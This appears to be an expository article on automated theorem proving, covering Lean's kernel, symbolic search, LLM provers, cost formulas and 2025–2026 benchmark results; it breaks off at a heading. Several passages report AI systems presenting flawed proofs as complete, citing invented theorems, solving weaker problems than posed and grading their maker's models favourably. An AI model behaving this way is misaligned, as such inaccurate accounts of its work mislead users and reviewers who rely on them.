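# Language Models and Symbolic Search as Theorem Provers: Reliability, Cost and Hybrid Systems

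## Formal proofs, symbolic search and language models

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. It is almost as old as the programmable computer, and engineers use it as well as mathematicians. Intel and AMD, for example, use it to verify that their processors divide correctly. There are two main kinds of prover today. A symbolic prover searches for a proof by applying fixed rules of inference to axioms and assumptions until it derives the statement. An LLM prover uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, to write the proof or its next step. A language model can write invalid steps, so something else has to check its output.

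A theorem prover may be called unreliable because it offers wrong proofs or because it often finds no proof, and these problems have different remedies. Soundness is a property of a set of rules, and a program that implements sound rules can still have bugs. People often call language models unreliable and costly, and symbolic provers sound but narrow, but this summary combines several questions.

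### A proof that a machine can check

Take the statement that if a natural number n is less than 2, then n + 3 is less than 5. On paper the proof is one sentence: add 3 to both sides. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, introduce the Lean language with nearly this example, and it takes two lines:

```lean
theorem add_three (n : Nat) (h : n < 2) : n + 3 < 5 := by
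  exact Nat.add_lt_add_right h 3
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. `n : Nat` introduces a natural number, `h : n < 2` introduces the assumption and names it `h`, and `n + 3 < 5` is the conclusion. The second line is the proof. It applies a theorem from Lean's library to `h` and 3. The theorem allows adding the same number on the right of both sides of an inequality.

This is a formal proof, meaning a proof in a logical language so precise that a program can check every step. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal statements and proofs. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are two others. The word `exact` is a tactic, a command that carries out one or many proof steps. It just supplies a finished argument, but other tactics run symbolic procedures. If you replace the second line with `omega`, Lean runs a procedure for linear arithmetic on whole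 numbers and finds the proof without being given the argument.

A tactic can be thousands of lines of code, but nobody has to trust it, because its output is a proof term, the complete argument in a minimal core language, which a small program called the kernel checks. A bug in `omega` can make it fail or produce a term that the kernel rejects, but the bug can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Rocq's manual describes the same arrangement, which computer scientists call the de Bruijn criterion. *What is the kernel?*, a page in a guide to Lean's type checker, explains that this design gives users extensible syntax and powerful automation while still letting a sceptic extract the proof term and check it without trusting those features.

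According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when Lean accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and its imports. For most mathematics the main import is Mathlib, Lean's shared, human-reviewed library of definitions and proved theorems. Rammal and colleagues report that it had roughly 2.1 million lines in May 2026, with strong coverage of algebra and category theory but large gaps in differential geometry and partial differential equations. If Mathlib lacks a concept, someone has to define it before anyone can state a theorem about it.

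### Sound, complete, decidable

A symbolic prover works with a calculus, a set of rules for deriving formulas from other formulas. Γ ⊢ α means that the rules derive the conclusion α from the assumptions Γ, and Γ ⊨ α means that α is true in every situation where all of Γ is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) uses these terms to define the two main virtues of a calculus, soundness and completeness. A calculus is sound if Γ ⊢ α always implies Γ ⊨ α. It is complete if Γ ⊨ α always implies Γ ⊢ α, so that every statement that follows from the assumptions has a proof, which a fair search will find given unlimited time. The encyclopedia ranks soundness higher. An unsound calculus can derive false conclusions from true premises, while an incomplete one leaves some true statements without a proof.

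A stronger property again is to have a decision procedure, an algorithm that always stops with a correct yes or no for every statement of one class. A class that has one is decidable. How much a symbolic prover can guarantee depends heavily on the class:

- Propositional logic, which combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or", "not" and "if", is decidable. A truth table for n variables has 2ⁿ rows and a program can go through them all.
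- Linear integer arithmetic covers whole numbers, addition and comparison, with "for all" and "there is", but no multiplication of one variable by another. The Polish logician Mojżesz Presburger gave a decision procedure in 1929. In the worst case its running time grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the statement.
- First-order logic, which allows "for all" and "there is" over arbitrary objects and relations, is only semi-decidable. If a statement follows from the assumptions, a complete search gets to a proof in finite time. If it doesn't follow, the search may run forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can always tell the two cases apart.
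- General mathematics is neither decidable nor completely axiomatizable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent list of axioms that a program could write out, and that covers basic arithmetic, leaves some truth about whole numbers unprovable.

All of these limits concern finding proofs. Checking a finished formal proof is easy by comparison, because the checker goes through it step by step and always finishes. This is why it makes sense to let an untrustworthy source write proofs.

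### How a symbolic prover searches

The best-known rule, resolution, lets a prover infer "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". Provers that use it work by refutation. They add the negation of the conclusion to the assumptions and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example of how search strategy affects proof length. The assumptions are that everything is P or Q, that whatever is P is R, and that whatever is Q is R. The claim to prove is that something is R. If nothing is R, then any object a is not R, so it is not P and must be Q. But whatever is Q is R, so a is R, which is a contradiction. This proof takes 8 lines, including the three assumptions and the negated claim. A program that resolves every possible pair of lines, level by level, needs 21 lines and derives "a is R" six times. The shorter proof uses linear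 resolution, a strategy that always builds on the most recent result. Research problems can need hundreds of thousands of steps, so the choice of strategy largely determines whether the prover makes progress on them.

Šinkarovs and Rawson (2026) describe what to expect from Vampire, a modern system of this kind that uses superposition, a calculus with special rules for equations. The user supplies a problem, and Vampire reports that it is a theorem, reports that it is not, or reaches its resource limit. The calculus is complete, but Vampire still reaches the limit on many provable statements.

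Vampire has no kernel, and they advise treating its proofs as untrusted. Their own prototype translates each Vampire proof back into Agda, another proof assistant, whose type checker then checks it. The prototype automatically produced a set of proofs about complex numbers that had taken professional Agda developers two full days. The claim that symbolic provers are sound is therefore true of the calculus, but the program's proofs must be either trusted or checked separately.

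### From 1954 to GPT-f

In 1954, Martin Davis programmed Presburger's procedure for the vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The procedure was so slow that the program's "great triumph", as he puts it in *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (Davis, 2001), was a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

The Logic Theorist of 1956, by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, imitated how a person looks for a proof, working backwards from the goal to easier subproblems. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the propositional part of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program with a complete method, which easily proved the examples in the book, including those the Logic Theorist had failed to prove. Wang went on to prove all of the roughly 400 *Principia*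 theorems in first-order logic with equality. He pointed out that this was possible only because they all fit one simple pattern of quantifiers.

Outside such patterns, the early programs ran into what Davis calls a combinatorial explosion. Paul Gilmore's first-order prover of 1960 tried candidate objects blindly and proved only the simplest theorems. Dag Prawitz saw that a program could delay choosing objects until it needed them. Davis and Hilary Putnam found fast ways to test large propositional formulas, and today's SAT solvers descend from their work. In 1965 J. A. Robinson combined these ideas in resolution, a single rule that is complete for first-order logic. But resolution alone could generate many thousands of clauses without reaching a proof.

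By the 1970s most researchers had accepted that large proofs would need human guidance. The survey *Consult the Scholar* (Averill, 2026) traces two lines of proof assistants back to that view. In the late 1960s N. G. de Bruijn's Automath represented proofs as terms that a program could type-check, as Rocq and Lean still do. LCF, developed at Edinburgh and Stanford in the 1970s, allowed only its primitive inference rules to construct theorems, and Isabelle inherits this design.

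People continued to use symbolic provers, sometimes on open problems. In the 1990s William McCune's program EQP proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean, which Alfred Tarski and many of his students had failed to settle. Researchers had already shown that proving one particular formula would be enough, and EQP had built-in methods for handling the commutative and associative laws in the problem.

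Proof assistants also use symbolic provers through tools called hammers. A hammer translates a goal from the proof assistant for outside symbolic provers and brings the proof back. Machine learning entered the field as a way to choose which of a library's thousands of facts to send with the goal. Averill reports that on a set of 252 problems, the symbolic provers E and SPASS together solved 104, while MaLARea, which learned to pick relevant facts, solved 165.

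Other learned systems wrote the proof steps themselves. MetaGen-IL, for example, used small recurrent neural networks, an older design, to generate proofs in the Metamath proof system. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-f, which instead used a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models. Every step in a Metamath proof substitutes expressions into an earlier theorem so that its conclusion matches the goal, and the theorem's hypotheses become the new goals. If the goal is 3 + 2 = 5, a natural step is transitivity, the rule that A = B and B = C give A = C. Matching the goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be any expression. The library's proof uses 4 + 1. A rule-based program has no good way to find this expression, but a model trained on many thousands of such steps may well generate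 it.

GPT-f's search starts with the theorem as the only open goal. For each goal, the model writes 32 candidate steps. A verifier rejects the invalid ones, and the hypotheses of the valid ones join a queue as new goals. The program takes goals from the queue in order of the probability the model gave to the steps leading to them, highest first. The search stops if it has not found a proof after 128 goals, or 256 in the final test. On about 1,000 theorems that Polu and Sutskever had held out of training, GPT-f proved 56.22%, against 21.16% for the best earlier system. The model with 700 million parameters scored 31.58% when trained only on formal proofs, and 42.56% when first trained on web text, code and mathematics papers. The Metamath community accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into its library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

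The division of labour is still much the same in LLM provers that use a checker. *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (Hou, 2026) describes Isabellm, in which a model suggests a few commands at a time and Isabelle tests each one, so correctness depends only on Isabelle. A model's harness is the program around it that supplies tools, feedback, memory and a stopping rule. In GPT-f the harness was little more than the queue and the verifier.

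### Blind search against good guesses

A language model can shorten a proof search by guessing likely steps. If there are b possible steps at every point and the proof is d steps long, a blind search may have to visit bᵈ nodes, which is 100 million for 10 choices and 8 steps. A model that writes the right step with probability 0.5 each time gets all eight right with probability 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. It would therefore need about 256 tries on average, or roughly 2,000 generated steps.

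This doesn't yet mean the model uses less compute, because each of its steps takes far more than a symbolic inference. On these numbers, it uses less overall if one of its steps takes less compute than about 50,000 symbolic inferences. The result is also very sensitive to the assumed 0.5 chance of success per step. At 0.9, 43% of tries succeed, while at 0.05 the model needs about 25 billion tries and blind search is much better. The number of tries still grows exponentially with proof length, so at 0.5 per step a 30-step proof takes about a billion tries. Real symbolic provers aren't blind, as the 8-line refutation shows, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how any actual pair of systems would compare.

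Two formulas follow for repeated attempts. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given problem succeeds, and assume that attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1/256, 256 attempts succeed 63% of the time and 1,000 attempts 98% of the time. If an attempt costs c and you keep going until one works, the expected cost is

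c/p.

To see why, let E be the expected cost. The first attempt adds c, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the process starts over, so E = c + (1 − p)E.

The formula c/p leaves out the cost of checking each attempt, which is close to zero when a kernel does it. If an expert has to read every attempt at a cost of r, the expected cost becomes (c + r)/p. For example, if an attempt costs $1, a careful reading costs $100, and one attempt in ten works, a proof costs $10 with a kernel and $1,010 with an expert reader.

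Both formulas assume that attempts are independent. This assumption fails within a harness that carries lessons from one attempt to the next, because p changes as the attempts go on. The formulas also give badly wrong answers if p is an average over many problems. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves in at least one of k separate attempts, and extrapolating from a small k to a large one can greatly overstate the result. In Polu and Sutskever's tests, GPT-f proved 42.90% of the validation theorems with 2 attempts each. If all the theorems were equally hard, that would imply p ≈ 0.24, and the formula would predict over 99.9% with 32 attempts, but GPT-f proved 56.50%. It proves some theorems on almost every attempt and others almost never, and more attempts do little for the second group. Going from 16 attempts to 32 added 2.45 percentage points.

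For the same reason, it is safer to measure compute per proof directly, by dividing the total compute, including failed attempts, by the number of proofs found. One evaluation of GPT-f's larger model used around 1,000 GPU-hours on about 1,000 theorems. The model proved between 42% and 47% of them, depending on its training, which works out to a little over two GPU-hours per proof.

### Four ways to be unreliable

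The word "unreliable" covers at least four different faults:

- A false proof is an argument that someone offers as a proof and that does not establish its statement.
- A missed proof is a failure to find a proof of a provable statement within the budget.
- Outcomes can differ between runs, so that the same system on the same problem succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday.
- A misformalization is a formal statement that does not say what its author meant.

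A sound checker eliminates false proofs of the formal statement but no other kind of error. The false proofs become missed proofs, and checking can add more, because a correct idea fails if its formal write-up contains a slip. Rammal and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the leading models typically failed on their first try to write a 20-line Lean proof of a standard statement, but eventually succeeded given enough time and tools. Symbolic provers also miss proofs when they reach their resource limit.

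Differences between runs also remain after proof checking, but they are much less harmful. When every accepted proof is good, a prover whose results vary is just one with p below 1, and the formulas above give the cost of that variation. A symbolic prover with the same settings and step limit normally does the same thing every time, so it is predictable, but running it again gains nothing unless the user changes the strategy or the limit.

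The checker can't detect misformalization. Suppose someone types `h : n < 0` in the example above in place of `h : n < 2`. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem is true only because its assumption never holds. The original second line no longer fits the new statement, but `omega` proves it, and the kernel accepts that proof. Rammal and colleagues list subtler cases from their own project, such as a theorem that covers one special family of groups when the textbook covers all groups, or a definition that has a theorem built into it. The Lean Language Reference accordingly distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The strictest check it describes, a tool called comparator, confirms that an untrusted proof establishes exactly a trusted statement from permitted axioms, but it still depends on the trusted statement being right. Symbolic provers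 have the same problem, since someone has to write their input too. To look for these errors, which the kernel can't catch, Rammal and colleagues have three language-model judges compare each formal statement with the textbook.

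## Proofs written in prose with no machine check

Mathematicians publish nearly all their proofs in prose, and language models can write them too. A proof assistant's kernel cannot check prose, so someone has to read each proof and look for false steps.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025

By early 2025 language models matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a final number. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested whether the models could also write proofs. Each model tried each of the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad four times. Two experienced judges marked each answer out of seven, for a maximum of 42 points per run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models released before the contest, averaged 10.3 points. A version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025 averaged 12.6, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2 or less.

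Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models presented almost every answer as a complete solution. The judges noted only two exceptions, both attempts by OpenAI's o3. Most of the errors were logical. o3-mini often labelled a step "trivial" when the whole proof depended on it. All four of Gemini's attempts at Problem 6 cited works that the judges could not find.

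Problem 5 asks for which positive integers k the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n, 0), …, C(n, n), divided by n + 1, is an integer for every positive n. Taking n = 2 gives (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is an integer only when k is even, so odd k are ruled out. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n, which checking small cases cannot do. Petrov and colleagues often saw models extend a pattern from small cases without proof. The model QwQ correctly deduced that all even k work but then gave only 2 as its final answer, which Petrov and colleagues blame on training that rewards a single final answer in a box.

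These scores are now out of date. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that in July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in prose within the contest's time limits and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal, though former medallists graded it rather than the Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which was officially certified.

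### An invalid rule of logic

Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025), in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, found a much simpler failure while collecting proof steps from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off. To prove one theorem, the model had to derive a contradiction from a deliberately wrong rule: if P implies Q, and P is false, then Q is false. The model gave no proof and wrote that the rule was "actually a valid principle in intuitionistic logic", a stricter logic than the usual one.

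To see that the rule is wrong, let P be "n is divisible by 4" and Q be "n is even". P implies Q for every whole number n. Now take n = 6. It is not divisible by 4, so P is false, but 6 is even, so Q is true. The correct rule, the contrapositive, runs the other way: if P implies Q and *Q* is false, then P is false. In Lean the contradiction takes one line:

```lean
theorem incons (h : ∀ P Q : Prop, (P → Q) → ¬P → ¬Q) : False :=
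  h False True (fun _ => trivial) (fun f => f) trivial
```

`h False True` applies the bad rule to a false P and a true Q. The remaining arguments prove that False implies True, that False does not hold, and that True does. The reply came from an old model in its weaker mode, so it is limited evidence about current models. But it was fluent and confident, and a reader who did not test the rule on a case could easily have accepted it.

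### Aletheia and 700 "open" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its research agent Aletheia on about 700 that the site listed as open. Aletheia, which is built on Gemini Deep Think, writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. A language model does both the writing and the checking, so passing the check does not guarantee that a proof is correct.

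*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the model first filtered its candidate solutions to Erdős problems with its own checks, and human experts then graded 200 of those that remained. The experts judged 13 of the 200 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct", meaning that these solutions answered the question Erdős had in mind and not an unintended reading of its wording.

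Aletheia's success rate can be put anywhere from 0.6% (4 of 700) to 6.5% (13 of 200), depending on which results and problems are counted. Dividing 13 by 700 gives 1.9%, but experts graded only 200 candidates, so this figure would count a correct proof as a failure if Aletheia's checker had wrongly rejected it. The 13 are also of different kinds. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Solvers to Research* that the study separates results that already existed in the literature from other progress, and Liu credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions of open problems. The term "open" was used loosely, since many problems on the list had stayed there because the literature was scattered or the wording ambiguous, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains. None of these percentages estimates Aletheia's chance on a problem that specialists have tried hard to solve.

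A model's proof can be correct without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found existing solutions in papers that Bloom did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and Weil deleted it. A kernel can confirm that a proof is valid, but it will accept a proof from an old paper as readily as a new one, so *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) seems wrong to argue that a formal proof settles whether a model proved something or merely retrieved it.

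### First Proof

The First Proof project avoids the problem of old solutions by using questions with unpublished answers. For the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) took ten questions from their own research. They had already proved each answer in about five pages, and they kept the posted answers encrypted until 13 February. The round had no formal grading scheme, and nobody verified how much human help a system had received. According to Liu, experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. OpenAI acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it had used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts. Its count is therefore better evidence of what the model can do with several tries and an expert reader than of what it can do in a single try.

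The second round was much stricter. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) ran all the systems themselves in late May and early June 2026. Each system got ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human interaction. Three of the four were harnesses from academic teams: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. API errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering Problem 6, which left 39 submissions.

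Thirty expert referees graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees per submission. They judged each proof to be essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or deserving of rejection. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade, meaning flawless or minor revisions. But only 17 submissions passed, while 3 needed major revisions and the referees rejected 19.

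| System | Submissions | Passed | Compute cost | Compute cost per passing proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness | 10 | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Timeouts or similar faults corrupted part of Momus's run, so its result may understate the design.

How long a problem had taken people was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6, in lattice theory, had taken its two authors four to five months of serious effort, but two systems proved it essentially flawlessly. Problem 4, in metric geometry, had taken Larry Guth about two weeks at a third of his working time, and no system made substantial progress on it. A closely related proof in the literature helped a lot. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a similar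 theorem, though two of them never cited his proof.

By the third round, in October 2026, the best systems solved most of the problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the number of correct answers out of ten: 9 for ProofCouncil, 7 for GPT-6 Astra, 4 for MerLean, 3 for Siege (a skill for Claude Opus 5.5) and 0 for Humanize, which uses open-weight models. The problems, most of the systems and the scoring had all changed since June, so pooling the rounds would be a mistake. Siege declined to answer five problems and scored zero on each. The new scale runs from −1 to 1, so declining can now score higher than submitting a bad proof. This seems like the right incentive when experts have to read every submission.

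### Four kinds of error

The second-round referee reports are public and give a good picture of how prose proofs go wrong.

Some proofs rest on a false lemma. In Problem 3, non-negative weights add up to 1, and each weight has a coin that lands heads with probability p. The problem is to find the p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. Some values are easy to rule out, such as p = 0.6. With two weights of 1/2, both coins would have to land heads, which happens with probability 0.36. The hard cases are those with p up to 1/3. The Moonshot Harness based its proof on a comparison lemma to which the referees constructed an explicit counterexample. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a similar lemma and cited sources that do not contain it. The referees noticed that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, a well-known open problem.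 That is a reason to doubt the lemma, but only a specialist is likely to notice the connection.

Other proofs skip a case or a step. On Problem 6, Momus split the argument into cases, solved an easy one and finished with an unjustified claim. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues found a similar error by Claude 3.7, which proved a fact for one index and then used it for all of them. On Problem 8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro went through the easy material at length and covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments. The referees repeatedly saw proofs with meticulous detail in the routine parts and very little in the difficult ones. Such proofs are harder to referee because careful writing in one part is no evidence that the rest is careful.

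A model may cite an invented theorem instead of proving the result. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to a numbered proposition in one of Guth's earlier papers, and deduced the result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. Guth had set the problem, so the invention was easy to catch. The model made a subtler error on Problem 5, citing a real result that holds "almost everywhere" (everywhere except possibly on a set of measure zero) as if it held everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions, and the organizers remarked that a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

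Finally, a system can work on a different problem from the one posed. The Moonshot Harness proved a weaker theorem than Problem 4 required. On Problem 10, Momus used a wrong definition of the central concept and cited a paper that predates the general definition to support it.

A proof checker would reject a proof that contains a false lemma, a skipped step, or an invented citation to a result that is not in the library. But it can detect that the problem has been changed only if a trusted person has fixed the formal statement in advance.

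### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that an internal model had written after attempting about 4,000 problems. Liu reports that about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI withdrew three papers for a sign error and revised fourteen. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones had none.

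Three retractions out of 722 is 0.4%, a lower bound on the share of faulty papers that could be far below the true figure. Liu and collaborators developed OSVerify, a checking tool in which one language-model agent proposes errors and another tests whether each is real. They ran it on eleven of OpenAI's preprints on central problems, and it found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. So a paper can contain a flawed proof of a true theorem, and an error count alone does not show how many theorems are in doubt.

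### What refereeing costs

Abouzaid and colleagues published their compute costs but not the cost of refereeing, so it has to be estimated. If all thirty referees worked through the two-day grading meeting, they spent 60 days in total, or about 1.5 days per submission. At an assumed $500 per day, refereeing would have cost about $770 per submission and about $30,000 for the whole round, compared with $9,100 for compute. This estimate leaves out the editors' work and the time spent writing the problems.

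Under the formula from the previous section, (c + r)/p, including the cost of human checking changes the comparison between systems. *ProofCouncil* (2026) compares ProofCouncil with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the nine problems that both answered, of which ProofCouncil solved six and ChatGPT four. On compute alone, ChatGPT costs about $27 per passing proof and ProofCouncil $531, about 20 times as much. With $770 of reading added to each attempt, ChatGPT comes to about $1,760 and ProofCouncil to about $1,680. When people do the checking, it can be worth spending hundreds of dollars on compute to avoid sending them a wrong proof. These figures depend on the assumed daily rate, but at $500 a day, reading is most of the cost for both systems.

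Even at this cost, the referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for automatic graders from the second round. It dropped the system with the most errors and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which left 16 out of about 30. Some of the disagreement was only about the grade. On Problem 1, for instance, one referee called ProofCouncil's proof flawless and another wanted clearer wording.

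Expert time is also limited. At 1.5 days each, reading 722 papers would take around 1,100 days, or about five years of one person's work. This is probably an underestimate, because First Proof submissions were limited to 12 pages and research papers are often longer.

Having another model check proofs first could save referees' time. When Petrov and colleagues tried this in 2025, two of their three model graders inflated scores by up to a factor of 22. The third, o4-mini, came closer to the human marks but favoured answers from OpenAI's models. Newer tools do better. Liu reports a test of OSVerify, using a deliberately weak model, on 94 First Proof solutions, 59 of them invalid. With a specially trained validator and a limit of 5% on wrongly rejected valid proofs, it rejected 62% of the invalid ones. Referees would still receive about 22 invalid proofs and 33 valid ones, so 40% of what they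 read would be wrong. A stronger model should improve on this, but leading models can also miss errors. OSVerify found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checks with leading models had found none.

### Mathematics that Mathlib cannot yet state

Prose proofs can cover more mathematics than machine-checked ones. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) acknowledge two limits of their benchmark, which accepts only Lean proofs. Mathlib, with at most a few short additions, has to contain the definitions for every problem. A model with a correct argument may also fail because it would first have to prove in Lean a standard result that Mathlib lacks. They grant that First Proof's human grading can handle problems that resist formalization and gives more nuanced verdicts, but object that it is subjective and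 must be repeated for every new system.

In the second round, ProofCouncil proved Problem 5, a result about a stochastic partial differential equation (one with random noise) whose drift term is infinitely concentrated at a single value. Its proof took a different route from the authors' and established a somewhat stronger intermediate fact. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless, and they needed only knowledge of the field to check it. A formal version would probably have required a good deal of library building first, because Mathlib had large gaps in partial differential equations, as Rammal and colleagues had found in May 2026.

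This is a strong reason to let models write prose but no reason to trust a prose proof that nobody has refereed. The boundary also moves, because people and models can write the missing definitions. Xena gives the example of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, whose statement alone currently takes over 10,000 lines of Lean on top of Mathlib. Someone who knows both the geometry and Lean then has to read those lines to check they state the right conjecture.

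## A language model working in a loop with Lean: the PutnamBench results

When Lean's kernel checks the proofs, a bad proof wastes only computing time. Lean can also check a proof while the model is still writing it, which matters even more.

Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time and a proof needs 100 steps. If nothing checks the individual steps, all 100 are right with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. The model would have to write about 38,000 complete proofs on average, or 3.8 million steps, to get one that works. Now suppose a checker tests every step and the model retries each one until it passes. A step then takes 1/0.9 tries on average, so the whole proof takes about 111 tries, only 11% more than if the model made no errors.

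This is too optimistic because it assumes that every accepted step is progress. To prove a < c, for example, a model may propose to prove a < b and b < c for some b it chooses. Lean accepts this step for any b, because the two new goals imply the old one. But if b is larger than c, the second goal is false, so no number of retries will prove it and the prover has to go back and choose again.

Error rates can be much higher than 10%. In the master's thesis *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks*, Sadi (2026) tested three older provers on 1,000 theorems from Mathlib and found that 75–83% of their well-formed steps were logically invalid. If only one step in five is right, an unchecked 10-step proof succeeds about once in ten million attempts, while a prover that checks each step and retries the failures needs about 50 step attempts. With Lean checking their steps,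 the three provers proved 40–46% of the theorems.

### From thousands of samples to a loop

PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from the Putnam, a yearly competition for North American undergraduates. People have written each problem as a formal statement in Lean, and the prover has to supply the proof. Many provers of 2024 and 2025 generated a whole proof, compiled it and, if it failed, generated another from scratch. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in January 2026. Self-play Theorem Prover had solved 8 problems with 3,200 attempts at each, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 with 1,024. Goedel-Prover-V2, which could revise a proof in response to Lean's error messages, had solved 86 with 184 attempts.

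Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searched for proofs step by step, as GPT-f had, and learned by reinforcement learning from which of its proofs Lean accepted. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with help from a separate geometry program. But it needed up to three days on one problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six. It scored 56% on PutnamBench.

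Requena and colleagues built a minimal prover, AxProverBase, to find out which parts of the newer provers mattered. A general-purpose model writes a proof, Lean compiles it, and the model gets the errors back and tries again, up to 50 times. Without feedback, each of several models solved only about 5% of a 100-problem sample, even with 20 separate proofs per problem. In the full loop, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7% of the whole benchmark with one run per problem. Returning the errors helped most, followed by letting the model keep notes on its failed attempts.

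One of their traces shows how Lean's feedback helped the model fix a proof. The problem is to prove that (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b² when ab = −ba in a ring, a system with addition and multiplication in which ab and ba may differ. The model's first attempt correctly cancelled the middle terms, but Lean rejected it because it used `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities that works only when multiplication commutes. The model's notes recorded this and listed the distributive laws to use instead. On the second attempt the model expanded the squares by hand and the proof compiled, which would not have happened without the error message.

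### How h1 works

At Meta, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) developed *h1*, a loop of the same general kind that did much better on PutnamBench. They published it on 30 October 2026. One iteration goes like this:

1. The model receives the original statement and a working file. The file contains the statement with the word `sorry` in place of the proof, which is Lean's placeholder for an unfinished part.
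2. The model edits part of the file. Lean compiles it immediately and returns the errors and the goals that remain open.
3. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib by description, by name or by the form of a statement. It can also try out a fragment of Lean without touching the file, or look up a definition.
4. The model submits the file when it has a complete proof. If it reaches a limit on the number of turns, 50 in some runs, the harness makes it submit what it has.
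5. A separate program, SafeVerify, checks the submission against the original statement, much as comparator does.
6. If SafeVerify rejects the file, another call to a language model condenses the whole transcript into notes. The next iteration starts with the file as it stands, the notes and an otherwise empty context.

The loop ends when SafeVerify accepts a proof or the money runs out. The loop includes no instructions to plan, split the theorem into lemmas or try several approaches in parallel, though the model may choose to do any of these. One Putnam proof took 1,123 rounds of note-taking, and the longest accepted file, a proof of the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology, has 7,124 lines.

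In the note-taking step, the notes may state as fact only what is in the file and what Lean returned. Anything else must be recorded as the prover's belief, because the model starts the next iteration with no memory and would treat a mistaken remark such as "the theorem is false" as settled. The notes must also not claim that the problem is too hard or still open. Moalla and colleagues added these rules after seeing such remarks lead the model to give up.

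The model may also prove that a statement is false, which has exposed several wrongly written ones.

### The symbolic part of an LLM proof

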